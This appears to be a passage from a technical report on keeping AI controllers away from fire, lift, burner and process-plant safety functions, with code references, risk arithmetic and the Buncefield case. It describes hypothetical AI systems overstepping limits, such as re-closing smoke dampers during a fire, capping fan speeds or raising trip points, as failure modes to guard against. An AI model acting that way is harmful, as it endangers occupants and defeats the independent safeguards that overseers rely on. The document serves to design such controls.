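Under the 2024 IBC, fans, dampers and automatic doors must reach their proper state and show it on the panel within 90 seconds of the alarm. The 2018 text in ICC's *Chapter 9 Fire Protection and Life Safety Systems* does not include this limit. Both versions require the equipment to be able to keep running for 20 minutes or one and a half times the calculated escape time, whichever is longer. A BMS override that expired after 15 minutes would therefore return control of the fan to the AI too early. The code also requires a weekly automatic test of the equipment, with exceptions where it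 would disrupt the building. An AI should not be able to cancel that test to save energy.

### Lifts

FacilitiesNet's *NFPA 72* explains that when smoke or heat threatens a lift, the fire alarm takes control and returns the car to a safe location. This is Phase I in ASME A17.1, the US lift code. The car travels without stopping to a designated floor, usually the main entrance, and opens its doors. If the smoke is on that floor, the car goes to an alternate one. A firefighter can then use a key inside the car to start Phase II, in which the car responds only to the controls inside it.

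A wrong lift command could deliver passengers to the burning floor, where smoke may block the door sensors and keep the doors from closing. NFPA 72 therefore restricts what can trigger a recall. According to Electrical Contractor's *Emergency Control Function Interface*, even a building that does not need a fire alarm system must connect its recall detectors to one, or to a dedicated fire alarm control unit. The BMS is not an accepted substitute. AI can still assign cars to calls in normal service, as long as the lift's own controller ignores its commands once recall begins.

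In Europe, ordinary lifts under EN 81-73 go to a safe floor when the fire signal arrives and are taken out of service there. Only lifts built to EN 81-72, the standard for firefighters' lifts, let a firefighter drive the car from inside. The US code requires both functions on most automatic lifts. In both systems the fire signal overrides normal dispatching, so the limit on AI is much the same.

### Doors

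A fire alarm can "release" a door in two opposite ways. It can release an electric lock, so people can push the door open, or it can release the magnet that holds a fire door open, so the door swings shut and blocks smoke. Software that treats both as a command to open will wrongly keep the fire door open.

Electric locks on escape routes generally have to unlock when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. An AI that runs access control must not be able to lock them again, because people could be trapped. It also should not assume that all doors behave alike. Cunningham Security notes that the effect of a power failure depends on the door and the approved design.

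During an attack, however, staff want the doors locked, and an intruder could set off the fire alarm to unlock them. The main changes in ICC's *2027 International Building Code* include a requirement that classroom doors lock from inside the room. A mechanical lock that keeps people out but always opens with the inside handle can provide both security and a way out, so an AI never has to decide whether a fire or an intruder is the greater danger.

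Changes to the access system may also need permission. The North Central Texas Council of Governments (2025) proposes that its member cities require a permit to install or modify an electronic access control system, but not to maintain one. An owner in a city that adopts this would have to ask the fire official whether a new access rule written by an AI counts as a modification.

### Burners

If unburned gas collects in a boiler, a spark can ignite it and blow the boiler apart. The burner's controller therefore follows a fixed sequence. It purges the combustion chamber by blowing air through it, lights a small flame, confirms that flame with a sensor and only then opens the main fuel valve. If the flame goes out, the flame safeguard closes the valves within seconds. In the US, NFPA 85 covers these controls for large boilers and ASME CSD-1 for smaller ones. EN 298 is the European standard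 for automatic burner controls.

An AI may request heat, or adjust the firing rate once the burner is alight. It should have no way to shorten the purge, imitate the flame signal or open a fuel valve. Even within these limits, an AI that switches the burner on and off too often can lose the energy it was meant to save, because each start repeats the purge, which blows heat up the chimney.

*Eliminating Black Boxes in Safety Applications* (O'Malley, 2014) argues for replacing sealed burner controllers with programmable safety controllers that give staff more information. One of O'Malley's customers spent two days finding out why a sealed controller had shut a boiler down. O'Malley was an executive at a company that supplied programmable controllers, but he reasonably argues that many incidents happen while staff are restarting equipment after a trip, so preventing needless trips reduces the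 number of dangerous restarts.

The added connections could also give an AI a route to the burner that a sealed box does not offer. An AI needs only read access to use the diagnostic data, so the owner can get that benefit without giving the AI a way to control the burner. Engineers abbreviate both "burner management system" and "building management system" to BMS, so a contract that gives an AI write access to "the BMS" should state which system it covers.

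### Emergency power and gas detection

The 2024 IBC requires standby power for smoke control so that it keeps working when the mains fail, plus a battery supply that keeps any part with volatile memory running through a 15-minute interruption. In Washington State, the City of Bellevue's *23.11.909.11 IFC 909.11 amended* (2020) explicitly extends the backup requirement to energy management systems used for smoke control. An AI that discharges batteries or runs generators to avoid peak electricity prices must not be able to draw on the reserve for these loads or operate the switches that transfer them between power sources.

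Refrigerant detectors in chiller rooms raise an alarm and start the ventilation fans when a leak could suffocate or poison someone, and carbon monoxide detectors in many garages work similarly. An AI may slow these fans at other times, but the detector's command must override the AI's. The AI should not be able to change the alarm threshold.

### A fire on floor 8

Suppose a 15-storey office building has one large supply fan, one large return fan and motorised dampers on every floor. Floors 7 to 9 are nearly empty at 7 p.m., so an AI has closed their dampers and slowed both fans. A fire starts on floor 8. The smoke-control plan is to extract air from floor 8 and blow air into floors 7 and 9. In the sequence below, the 90-second limit comes from the 2024 IBC and the other times are illustrative.

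| Time from alarm | In command | Fans and dampers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | AI, through the BMS | The firefighters' switches are on auto, so the AI may close dampers and slow fans |
| 0 seconds | Fire alarm panel | A detector on floor 8 trips, and the panel orders the floor-8 smoke sequence |
| 2 seconds | Smoke-control controller | It discards the AI's commands and holds the fans at low speed |
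| 5 to 60 seconds | Smoke-control controller | Supply dampers open on 7 and 9, and the return damper opens on 8. The recirculation damper shuts, so smoke will go outdoors |
| 60 to 85 seconds | Smoke-control controller | Position switches confirm the dampers, and the fans speed up |
| 90 seconds | Smoke-control controller | The firefighters' panel shows every device in its final state |
| 4 minutes | Smoke-control controller | The AI detects heavy airflow on empty floors and sends "close" commands, which the controller refuses |
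| 9 minutes | Firefighters | They find smoke on floor 10 and switch its supply damper to open, which overrides the automatic sequence |
| After the fire | Firefighters, then staff | Firefighters return the switches to auto, staff reset the alarm, and a person turns the AI back on |

A badly integrated system could fail at several of these steps. An information-only gateway might be the alarm's sole path to the ventilation controllers. If that gateway had crashed, nothing would happen at 2 seconds and the dampers would stay where the AI had left them.

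The fans might also start too soon. Before the AI was installed, the dampers on floors 7 and 9 were normally open, so the installer may never have timed the sequence with them shut. Now they have further to travel, and a fan on a simple timer would push air against dampers that are still closed.

At 4 minutes, a controller that always follows the most recent command would close the dampers again. Building networks can prevent this by ranking commands, as the common protocol BACnet does with numbered priorities, but only if the installer assigned the ranks correctly.

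A changed setting is harder to spot than a bad command. If the AI has earlier lowered the maximum speed in the fan's motor drive to 40%, the fan will run at only 40% when the smoke sequence orders full speed, even though the system has followed every command in the right order of priority. Giving the fire command a higher priority does not help, because the speed cap is a setting and does not compete with that command. The AI therefore needs to be blocked from changing the drive's limits as well as the smoke-control mode.

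The IBC's acceptance test could find most of these faults. Testers trip a detector in each smoke zone, then check the firefighters' override and operation on standby power. An owner who adds an AI should repeat the test with the AI running and the dampers set as far as possible from the positions needed in a fire. In the 2018 text, however, up to 10 years can pass between periodic tests of the fire alarm and smoke control working together. An AI installed two years after one test could run for eight years before the next. The code forbids changes to a fire protection system without the building official's approval, but an owner may not think of installing energy software as such a change.

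### The New York proposal

In *It's Time to Treat New York's AI Building Systems*, Michaels argues that the city should close this gap. She writes that New York has no rule requiring inspection of AI control software in private buildings, and that neither its buildings department nor its fire department audits the logic behind AI decisions after people move in. Her main worry is that software changes after the inspection. A cloud update can alter an alarm threshold, or a supplier's "optimization" can reduce fan speeds, without any physical change to the equipment.

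Under her proposal, any AI that controls access, safety or core building functions would need a permit and a plan review by the buildings department. Independent reviewers would certify it before anyone occupied the building. They would test what happens when the cloud connection fails, a sensor gives false readings or the AI misclassifies something. They would retest it every year, or at least every two years, and check samples of its decisions for drift. A person would have to approve high-risk actions.

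When Michaels wrote this, she was completing a master's degree in global security, conflict and cyber crime at New York University and had worked for a construction firm in the city. A rule like hers would create work in the field she was entering, but that does not affect whether the gap exists. She describes what could go wrong but gives no case in which a building's AI caused a fire-safety failure. The only incident she cites, a 2023 ransomware attack on the controls company Johnson Controls, involved a supplier's computers and not an AI.

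The obvious objections are cost and delay, and she estimates neither. Experience with fire alarms suggests both could be substantial. Cunningham Security reports that in a building with many tenants, arranging access for a fire alarm test can take as much planning as the test itself, with notices, escorts, after-hours work and return visits for locked rooms. If every software update needed a new certificate, owners might also put off security patches, leaving the building easier to attack. A small landlord might give up the AI and its energy savings, or install it without telling anyone.

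An annual test also suits her own examples badly. If a supplier pushes a bad access rule at 2 a.m. the day after the inspection, it could stay in place for a year. The fire alarm code handles this better because it requires a test when the system changes. New York could apply that principle only to AI that can write to equipment with an emergency function. The owner would repeat the fire test when the AI's permissions, or the controls that enforce them, change. Model updates would not need a new test as long as those controls are separate from the model and the supplier cannot alter them remotely. This would cost far less than certifying every AI in every building, and it would cover the fan and dampers on floor 8. It would not cover an AI that does its everyday job badly, so the city would still need some of the wider review Michaels proposes.

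## Independent protection in industrial plants and the arithmetic of risk

Building codes list the equipment that has to work in an emergency, and the people and devices that may command it. Chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots vary too much for a standard list, so their owners estimate how often each kind of accident could happen, decide what frequency they can tolerate, and add protection until the estimate falls below it. An AI with write access can affect almost every number in that estimate, so the same arithmetic helps show which kinds of access a plant can safely allow.

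### The layers in order

Engineers often draw a plant's protection layers as an onion around the process. A podcast on IEC 61511 from Kenexis, a safety consultancy, illustrates several of these layers with a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes inside a gas-fired chamber. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. In some refinery heaters, the tubes contain toxic and flammable gases at more than 1,000 pounds per square inch.

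| Layer, from the inside out | In a fired heater | How an AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Process design | Tubes strong enough to survive a short loss of flow | Running them hotter, which ages the metal |
| Basic process control system (BPCS) | Cuts the burner to a minimum flame when the flow drops | Sending the burner a competing command |
| Alarm and operator | A tube-temperature alarm prompts the operator to act | Moving the alarm limit, or causing so many alarms that nobody notices this one |
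| Safety instrumented system (SIS) | Shuts off the fuel gas | Changing the trip point or setting a bypass |
| Relief device | A spring-loaded valve releases excess pressure | Creating more flow than the valve can release |

If these layers fail, water curtains, the plant's fire brigade and the public emergency services can still limit the harm.

The minimum flame is meant to avoid the expense of a full trip. After a trip, staff have to purge the chamber and relight the burner, which can spoil the product or force them to restart other equipment. The tubes usually take many minutes or longer to fail, so some owners delay the SIS trip to give the BPCS time to correct the problem first.

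Each layer needs enough time to act before the next one is needed. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance that Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group published in 2009, applies this to a 10,000-cubic-metre tank that fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The automatic trip takes two minutes to stop the flow. In that time 40 cubic metres enter the tank, so the trip has to act 8 centimetres below the overfill level. The alarm is set another 20 centimetres lower to allow five minutes for a response.

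If an AI could raise the flow to 1,800 cubic metres an hour, the level would rise 12 centimetres while the trip was stopping the flow, and the tank would overflow even though every layer had worked as designed. A pump with a maximum capacity of 1,200 cubic metres an hour prevents this because software cannot raise that limit.

### What independence requires

Under IEC 61511, a safeguard counts as a separate layer only if it suits the specific accident, works independently of the other layers, is dependable and can be tested regularly. The heater's relief valve fails the first condition if the danger is overheating, because a tube softened by heat can burst at a pressure too low to open the valve. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) applies the same four conditions to British fuel depots.

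The 2009 guidance requires every part of an alarm layer, including the operator and the valve, to differ from the parts used by other layers and from whatever failed in the first place. Chambers and Pearson found studies that broke this rule by counting a tank gauge's high-level alarm as protection when the scenario began with that gauge failing.

Separate parts can also fail together from a common cause. The first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) gives the example of material that plugs both a relief valve and the SIS sensors. People can share a cause of failure too. In one study that Chambers and Pearson reviewed, a second operator checked the first one's reading of a tank level. The analyst gave each operator an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get 1 in a million. But people who work together at the same site tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check may add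 little. An owner who has one AI model check another should expect the same problem, particularly if both models were trained on the same data.

A communication path between the BPCS and the SIS can also weaken their independence. Batch plants, which make different products in the same vessel, may need a different trip setting for each recipe, and operators may select the recipe through the BPCS. An AI that chooses recipes in such a plant also chooses trip settings, even if nobody has given it access to the SIS. A key switch that blocks changes to the SIS program would not necessarily prevent this. The standard calls for limiting writes to specific SIS variables and checking that the SIS has received the right selection. If the AI makes the selection, a person or a separate measurement has to provide that check.

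### How the standards assign a SIL

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and manufacturers use it to develop products. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. The owner estimates how often an accident would happen without the safety function, then divides that by the tolerable frequency to get the risk reduction the function must provide. A risk reduction of 200 means the function may fail at most once in 200 demands, which is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005. The PFD determines the safety integrity level (SIL).

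| SIL | PFD, for functions that rarely have to act | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures an hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

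IEC tells process plants to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. If an analysis calls for SIL 4, the owner should consider redesigning the process or adding other layers of protection.

A function must also meet requirements besides its calculated PFD. For sensors and valves, the 2003 edition normally requires a SIL 2 function to keep working after one dangerous hardware fault, and a SIL 3 function after two. The standard also separates random failures, such as a worn-out part, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or programming. Engineers can estimate a rate for random failures, but IEC states that they cannot do so for systematic ones, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. A bad decision by an AI is usually a systematic failure, since similar conditions can produce it again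 in every plant that runs the same model.

### The limit on claims for ordinary control

The threshold of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour in HSE's guidance also appears in IEC 61511. Under clause 8.2.2 of the 2003 edition, owners may not assume a lower rate for a basic process control system (BPCS) that was not built to the standard. The 2016 wording, as Kenexis reads it out, keeps the same number. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the limit equals 0.0876 dangerous failures, which most companies round to 0.1.

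The limit matches the lower end of SIL 1 for functions in continuous use, so an owner who claims a better rate has to treat the controller as a safety system. Engineers often complain that the limit is too pessimistic, and Kenexis largely agrees. If every control loop failed once in 10 years, even a very small plant with 100 loops would have 10 failures a year, more than most plants see. Kenexis still defends the limit, partly because staff can usually change an ordinary loop, or leave it in manual, without formal review.

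An AI that writes setpoints is part of the control function, so the limit applies to it. Chambers and Pearson explain that the limit covers the whole function, not each part separately. In their example, a level sensor fails 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, the logic 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ times and the valve 5 × 10⁻⁶ times. Each rate is below the limit, but together they add up to 10⁻⁵ an hour, which just meets it. If an AI adds failures of its own, the true rate is higher than 10⁻⁵ an hour, and the owner has to use the higher figure.

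Companies also cannot simply assign a new AI the rate of 0.1 a year that they use for familiar control loops. IEC asks for at least 70% statistical confidence in failure data on safety components. By that standard, an AI would need about 12 years without a dangerous excursion to support a claim of 0.1 a year, and about 30 years for 95% confidence. Several identical plants could accumulate that operating experience faster. It is harder to decide how much of the record still counts after someone retrains the model.

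The BPCS can also count as a protection layer, but only for reducing risk by a factor of up to 10, and Kenexis advises against claiming any reduction if the same control loop started the problem. An AI that detects rising pressure and reduces the flow could therefore be credited with a factor of 10 at most, and with no reduction if it caused the rise.

A drawback of the limit is that it gives owners no credit for a better controller. Even if an AI caused only one excursion every 50 years, the owner would still have to assume about one every 11 years or build the whole loop to IEC 61511. Meeting that standard with a learned model is difficult because, as Myklebust and colleagues point out, existing functional safety standards do not cover steps such as training and retraining.

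### A worked example

An AI controls a pressure vessel by writing setpoints. The owner assumes that it drives the pressure to a dangerous level 0.1 times a year. A relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 protects the vessel, and the company will tolerate a rupture 0.000005 times a year, or once in 200,000 years. Engineers call the calculation a layer of protection analysis (LOPA):

rupture frequency = excursions a year × PFD of the SIS × PFD of the relief valve

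Without a SIS, the vessel would rupture 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year. The SIS therefore needs a PFD of 0.000005 / 0.001 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band.

To check whether a proposed design is good enough, engineers often use the approximation

PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices and T is the time between tests. Just after a test, the function almost certainly works. The chance that it has failed then grows steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average is half of that. With λ at 0.000001 an hour and a test every 8,760 hours, the PFD is 0.0044. The design passes, with a rupture frequency of 0.0000044 a year.

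The SIS passes by a small margin. If the owner tests it every two years to save money, the PFD doubles to 0.0088. That is still SIL 2, but the rupture frequency is now almost twice the target, so an owner whose contract specifies only "a SIL 2 system" can end up with too little protection. If technicians bypass the SIS for one day a year while the plant keeps running, the PFD rises by 1/365, or 0.0027, to 0.0071. For this reason, IEC requires the owner to provide other protection during repairs. The ordinary level-control loop that Chambers and Pearson describe fails ten times as often as this SIS, so with a yearly test it would have a PFD of 0.044 and reach only SIL 1.

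| Case | Calculation | Ruptures a year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.1 × 0.0044 × 0.01 | 0.0000044 | 0.9 times |
| Test every two years | 0.1 × 0.0088 × 0.01 | 0.0000088 | 1.8 times |
| AI can change the trip point | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.001 | 200 times |
| Five excursions a year, by simple multiplication | 5 × 0.005 × 0.01 | 0.00025 | 50 times |
| Five excursions a year, corrected | 0.0088 × 0.01 | 0.000088 | 18 times |

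### If the AI can change the trip point

Without Koelemij's rule against letting AI change trip settings, an AI that overestimates the safe pressure may raise both the setpoint and the trip point. The SIS then does nothing during the excursions it is meant to stop, so the analyst has to give it a PFD of 1, and this plant's rupture frequency rises to 200 times the target.

The SIS already has a PFD of 0.0044 against a required maximum of 0.005, so the AI could disable the trip in at most about 1 in 1,600 excursions. With one excursion every 10 years, nobody could collect enough evidence to show that the AI would disable it that rarely. Removing the AI's access to the trip point is much easier than proving that the AI will not misuse it.

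### If the AI runs close to the limit

Suppose instead that the AI leaves the trip point alone but runs close to it to save energy, causing five excursions a year. With the SIS at its required PFD of 0.005, simple multiplication gives an accident rate 50 times the target.

That overstates the danger, because the formula no longer applies. A PFD is useful for a function that sits idle for years and may have failed unnoticed. Here an excursion occurs about every ten weeks, so the next one soon exposes a failed SIS, and the relief valve has to act instead. If staff repair the SIS each time, the relief valve is needed no more often than the SIS fails. The SIS fails 0.0088 times a year, which gives at most 18 times the target.

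The IEC recommends the criteria for continuous use when demands on the SIS come more than once a year. The SIS may then fail at most 0.0005 times a year, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. This limit falls in the SIL 3 range, so the plant needs a better SIS than the one it has.

IEC 61511 requires owners to compare the actual demand rate with the rate they assumed. An underestimate can show up within two years. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more excursions in the AI's first two years would be less than 2%. An owner who sees two in that period should move the AI's bounds further from the limit immediately, without waiting for the annual review.

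### Machines, power lines and reactors

Other industries use the same separation. An interlock on a machine guard stops a robot or press when someone opens the gate. Workers may open the gate many times in a shift, so designers usually judge the interlock by its dangerous failures per hour, under the machinery standards IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. If an AI plans the robot's movements, it should have no access to the interlock, and the robot also needs a speed limit that the AI cannot change, because a faster robot takes longer to stop and could still be moving when the worker reaches it.

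On the power grid, protective relays open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when the current or voltage indicates a fault. An AI can help schedule power flows without being able to change the relay settings. An overly sensitive setting is also dangerous, because it can disconnect a healthy line, which pushes that line's load onto neighbouring lines and can spread a blackout.

Nuclear reactors have several separate measuring channels that vote on whether to shut the reactor down. The fuel still gives off heat after shutdown, so protection also has to keep the cooling running. In *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, Sovrano and Masetti (2022) trace the influence of IEC 61508 on the standards for railways, machinery and process plants, and cite nuclear power for examples of SIL 4 systems, which are rare. Reactor software has its own standard, IEC 60880.

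### Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had a control layer, alarms and an independent trip. They all failed in one night, and no AI was involved. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' report on the causes, Tank 912 was filling with petrol early on 11 December 2005. At 3:05 a.m. its gauge stuck, so the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. All three of the gauge's alarms relied on that reading, so none sounded.

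A separate high-level switch should then have closed the valves. Its test lever had to be padlocked in the working position, but the installers thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off, so the switch did not work. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37 a.m., and more than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour exploded just after 6 a.m., probably because the fire pump sparked as it started. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because it happened early on a Sunday. HSE's *Buncefield response* records convictions of five companies and almost £10 million in fines and costs.

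At Buncefield, the gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and the overflow, a rate of about 50 times a year. The alarms failed whenever the gauge did, and a test had left the switch disabled. An analyst might have multiplied a gauge failure rate of 0.1 a year by 0.1 for the alarms and 0.01 for the switch, and predicted one overflow in 10,000 years. All three inputs would have been wrong, the last because the formula for the switch assumes that a test leaves the equipment working.

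The supervisors also relied on the alarms to tell them when to stop filling, and sometimes let the level rise past the highest alarm. The alarms had become part of ordinary control, so the switch was the only real protection left. An AI can cause the same loss of protection if staff stop watching a process because it usually runs well.

Anyone in the depot's control room could also change any setting in the gauging system, including the alarm levels. The regulators found no sign that this contributed to the accident, but an AI agent using an operator's account could have made the same changes. Supervisors could not rely on the red emergency "stop" button on their screen, because nobody had ever connected it to the valves.

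A program with read-only access might have helped by noticing that the measured level stayed constant while petrol was flowing in. This would not have required AI, since later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm for this mismatch. UKOPA (2008), an association of pipeline operators, reports that the official investigators recommended an automatic overfill prevention system that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. At a depot that follows this advice, an AI could use the gauge to control filling without having any connection to the device that stops an overflow.

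### Whether the numbers can support a limit

Some engineers doubt that figures like these mean much, and the studies that followed Buncefield support that doubt. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, collected 15 risk studies of fuel tanks, most of them storing petrol. Estimates of how often something would go wrong and start an overfill ranged from about 0.0002 to about 12 times a year. The sites differed, and the analysts divided up the problem in different ways, but those differences can hardly explain the whole range. Many of the studies counted the same safeguard twice or took error rates from a standard without justifying them. Only one tested how far its result depended on its assumptions. In the later review by Chambers and Pearson, an engineer said his company had always used the same human error rates, but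 he could not say where they came from.

The industry seems to choose SIL 2 more out of habit than on the basis of its calculations. Eleven of the 15 studies ended with a SIL 2 target, but by their own figures, the PFD they needed ranged from 0.47, which is too weak to count as any SIL, to 0.0005, which requires SIL 3.

This is a strong objection to using a LOPA to prove that a plant is safe. It weakens the case for keeping an AI out of the SIS much less, because that case depends on the ratio of the rupture risk without the SIS to the risk with it. Losing a SIS with a PFD of 0.005 makes a rupture 200 times as likely, whether excursions happen once in 10 years or once in 100. If the true PFD is 0.05, losing the SIS still makes a rupture 20 times as likely.

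Uncertainty is also the reason for a claim limit. Chambers and colleagues note that the limit applies even when a detailed analysis of a control system produces a lower failure rate. Chambers and Pearson want analysts to choose conservative values where the evidence is weak, and the evidence for a new AI is nearly always weak. With this caution, an owner may pay for a SIS that is better than the plant needs, and the extra equipment can cause more needless trips. For a vessel whose failure could kill people, the caution still seems worthwhile.

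The objection is most serious when an owner uses the arithmetic to give an AI more freedom. The pressure vessel met its target by 12%, but that margin is meaningless if the excursion rate could be wrong by a factor of 10. Before widening the AI's bounds, the owner should repeat the calculation with ten times the expected number of excursions. For this vessel, that would be one a year, and the SIS would need a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3. Keeping the AI further from the trip point will usually cost less than building a SIL 3 system.

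## AI inside a safety function and what the standards allow

The pressure-vessel calculation assumed a SIS with conventional logic, whose trip rule an engineer can read. A developer who replaces that logic with a learned model has to show that the model achieves the same PFD. The hard part is showing that the software will make the right decision when a dangerous condition arises. The hardware poses no special problem, because a chip running a neural network wears out like any other chip.

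### Why the usual software methods fit badly

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 write down what the software must do, design and code it in small parts, and test each part against its requirement. The safety integrity level (SIL) determines how rigorous their techniques must be. ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), explains that this process suits machine learning poorly because training data largely replace the written specification.

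A camera that has to stop a press when someone reaches in must recognize a hand in any glove and any light. Nobody can describe every such case in writing, and no test set covers every possible image. Retraining the model to fix one error may also change its other responses. Conditions can also change after testing, for example when the lens gets dirty or the company buys new uniforms.

Models that keep learning in service are even harder to approve. ISO/IEC warns that frequent cases can dominate training at the expense of rare but critical ones, which are the cases a safety function exists to handle. Each update also moves the model further from the version engineers tested.

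Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, doubt that a committee could cover machine learning by writing new tables of techniques with a column for each SIL. The existing standards do not measure how effective each software technique is, so nobody can show that a new technique for AI is as good as the old one at the same SIL. Adler and Klaes also put the error rate of typical classification models between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, while a SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Models have improved since 2022, but a lower error rate does not solve the problem of comparing techniques.

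### What the current edition says about AI

The edition in force dates from 2010. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, says the software part of that edition rates AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A designer may still use AI where it is "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor.

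The entry may also cover less than it seems to, because it appears to concern AI that corrects faults in a running system, not AI that detects people or predicts pressure. Analog Devices also quotes a more favourable passage elsewhere in the standard, on AI that supports supervision in a separate channel. The 2010 text therefore gives engineers little guidance on modern neural networks. Other standards are stricter, and ISO/IEC notes that some explicitly forbid AI in safety functions.

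### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts each application by what the AI does (its usage level) and by how well existing methods can verify it. The examples below are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A camera model stops a press when someone reaches in |
| A2 | Runs in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model checks whether a SIS sensor is wearing out |
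| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system but does not run in it | A coding agent drafts trip logic or proposes tests |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An AI moves setpoints and so changes how often the SIS has to act |
| D | Stays outside, with enough separation that it cannot affect the safety function | An AI displays a forecast based on copied sensor readings |

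The difference between B1 and B2, as between A1 and A2, is whether automated decisions are possible.

The technology class describes the evidence that developers can produce. Developers can develop and review a class I system entirely with existing functional safety standards. A small model of a well-understood physical relationship may qualify, because engineers can check it against the known science. Existing standards only partly cover a class II system, but developers can identify other properties and methods to fill the gap. For class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods.

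The level and the class determine what a developer has to prove. A developer can use a class I model in a safety function with the same evidence as for other software. For a class II model at level A1, the developer selects the properties that matter, such as robustness to poor lighting, and sets acceptance criteria for collecting the data, training the model and producing its outputs. There is no accepted way to use a class III model in a safety function. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class, because the developer has to show that the model is separated from the safety function, not that the model itself is safe.

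Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim level D. An AI that writes setpoints will rarely qualify, even if it has no connection to the SIS, because it affects the demand rate.

### Three architectures

TR 5469 also describes three ways to build a system around a model that will sometimes be wrong. In one, a conventional backup takes over when a detector identifies unsafe conditions. The backup may be another controller or a fixed safe action, such as stopping. The system's safety depends on the detector, which may not trigger when the model's output is wrong but shows no sign of uncertainty.

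Another option is a conventional supervisor that keeps the model's output within fixed limits, much as a command filter does in ordinary control, so that the limits provide the protection. This suits models that issue commands, such as a robot's speed, which the supervisor can cap. It suits detection models less well, because a supervisor cannot correct a camera that has failed to detect a person.

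A redundant system combines several models by voting. Suppose three camera models each miss 1 person in 100, and the machine stops if at least two detect someone. If their errors were independent, the system would miss about 1 person in 3,400. If a tenth of each model's misses had a shared cause, such as training images that include no kneeling workers, the system would miss about 1 in 800.

Designers can combine the three by keeping a vote between models inside fixed limits and adding a conventional backup. This is safer than using any one of them alone, but each addition needs testing and maintenance.

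### From guidance to requirements

TR 5469 is guidance, and a manufacturer cannot certify a product against it. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. Its first part will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing it together.

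ISO/IEC closed the committee-draft ballot on Part 3, which contains worked examples, on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version that needs further drafting and approval. In October 2026, researchers in Norway still described the specification as under development.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC (2026) lists its final vote as closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition defines three AI-related classes of software technology and adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken.

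The draft scope of the new edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from Britain's standards body, BSI, covers class I software directly and class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. If the published edition keeps this wording, a developer with a class II model will need both documents, and TS 22440, which contains the specific requirements for AI, may be published later. A plant owner who buys an "AI safety system" before then should ask which standard the certificate refers to and whether it covers the model or only the hardware.

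### How much testing would be enough

If the development process cannot provide the evidence, a developer might try to get it from testing alone. Suppose a safety function fails with probability p each time it has to act. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that a function's probability of failure on demand is below p, the developer needs about 3/p successful demands in a row, because a function that failed with probability p would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. For functions in continuous use, the same reasoning gives about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure, where λ is the target hourly rate of such failures.

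| Weakest performance in the band | Successful demands, if the function rarely has to act | Failure-free hours, if it is in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | About 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | About 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | About 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | About 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

A laboratory could probably stage the 300 gas leaks needed to support a PFD below 0.01, and perhaps the 3,000 needed to support one below 0.001. A single machine could not accumulate the required 30 million hours, but 3,400 identical machines could do so in a year. One failure raises the requirement by more than half, to about 470 demands for a PFD below 0.01.

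These figures assume that the demands are independent of each other, so 300 readings from one leak count as one demand. They also assume that the demands resemble those that will occur in service, including rare and difficult ones, and that someone notices every failure. Simulation can supply thousands of demands overnight, but the result depends on whether the simulator reproduces the conditions that would make the model fail.

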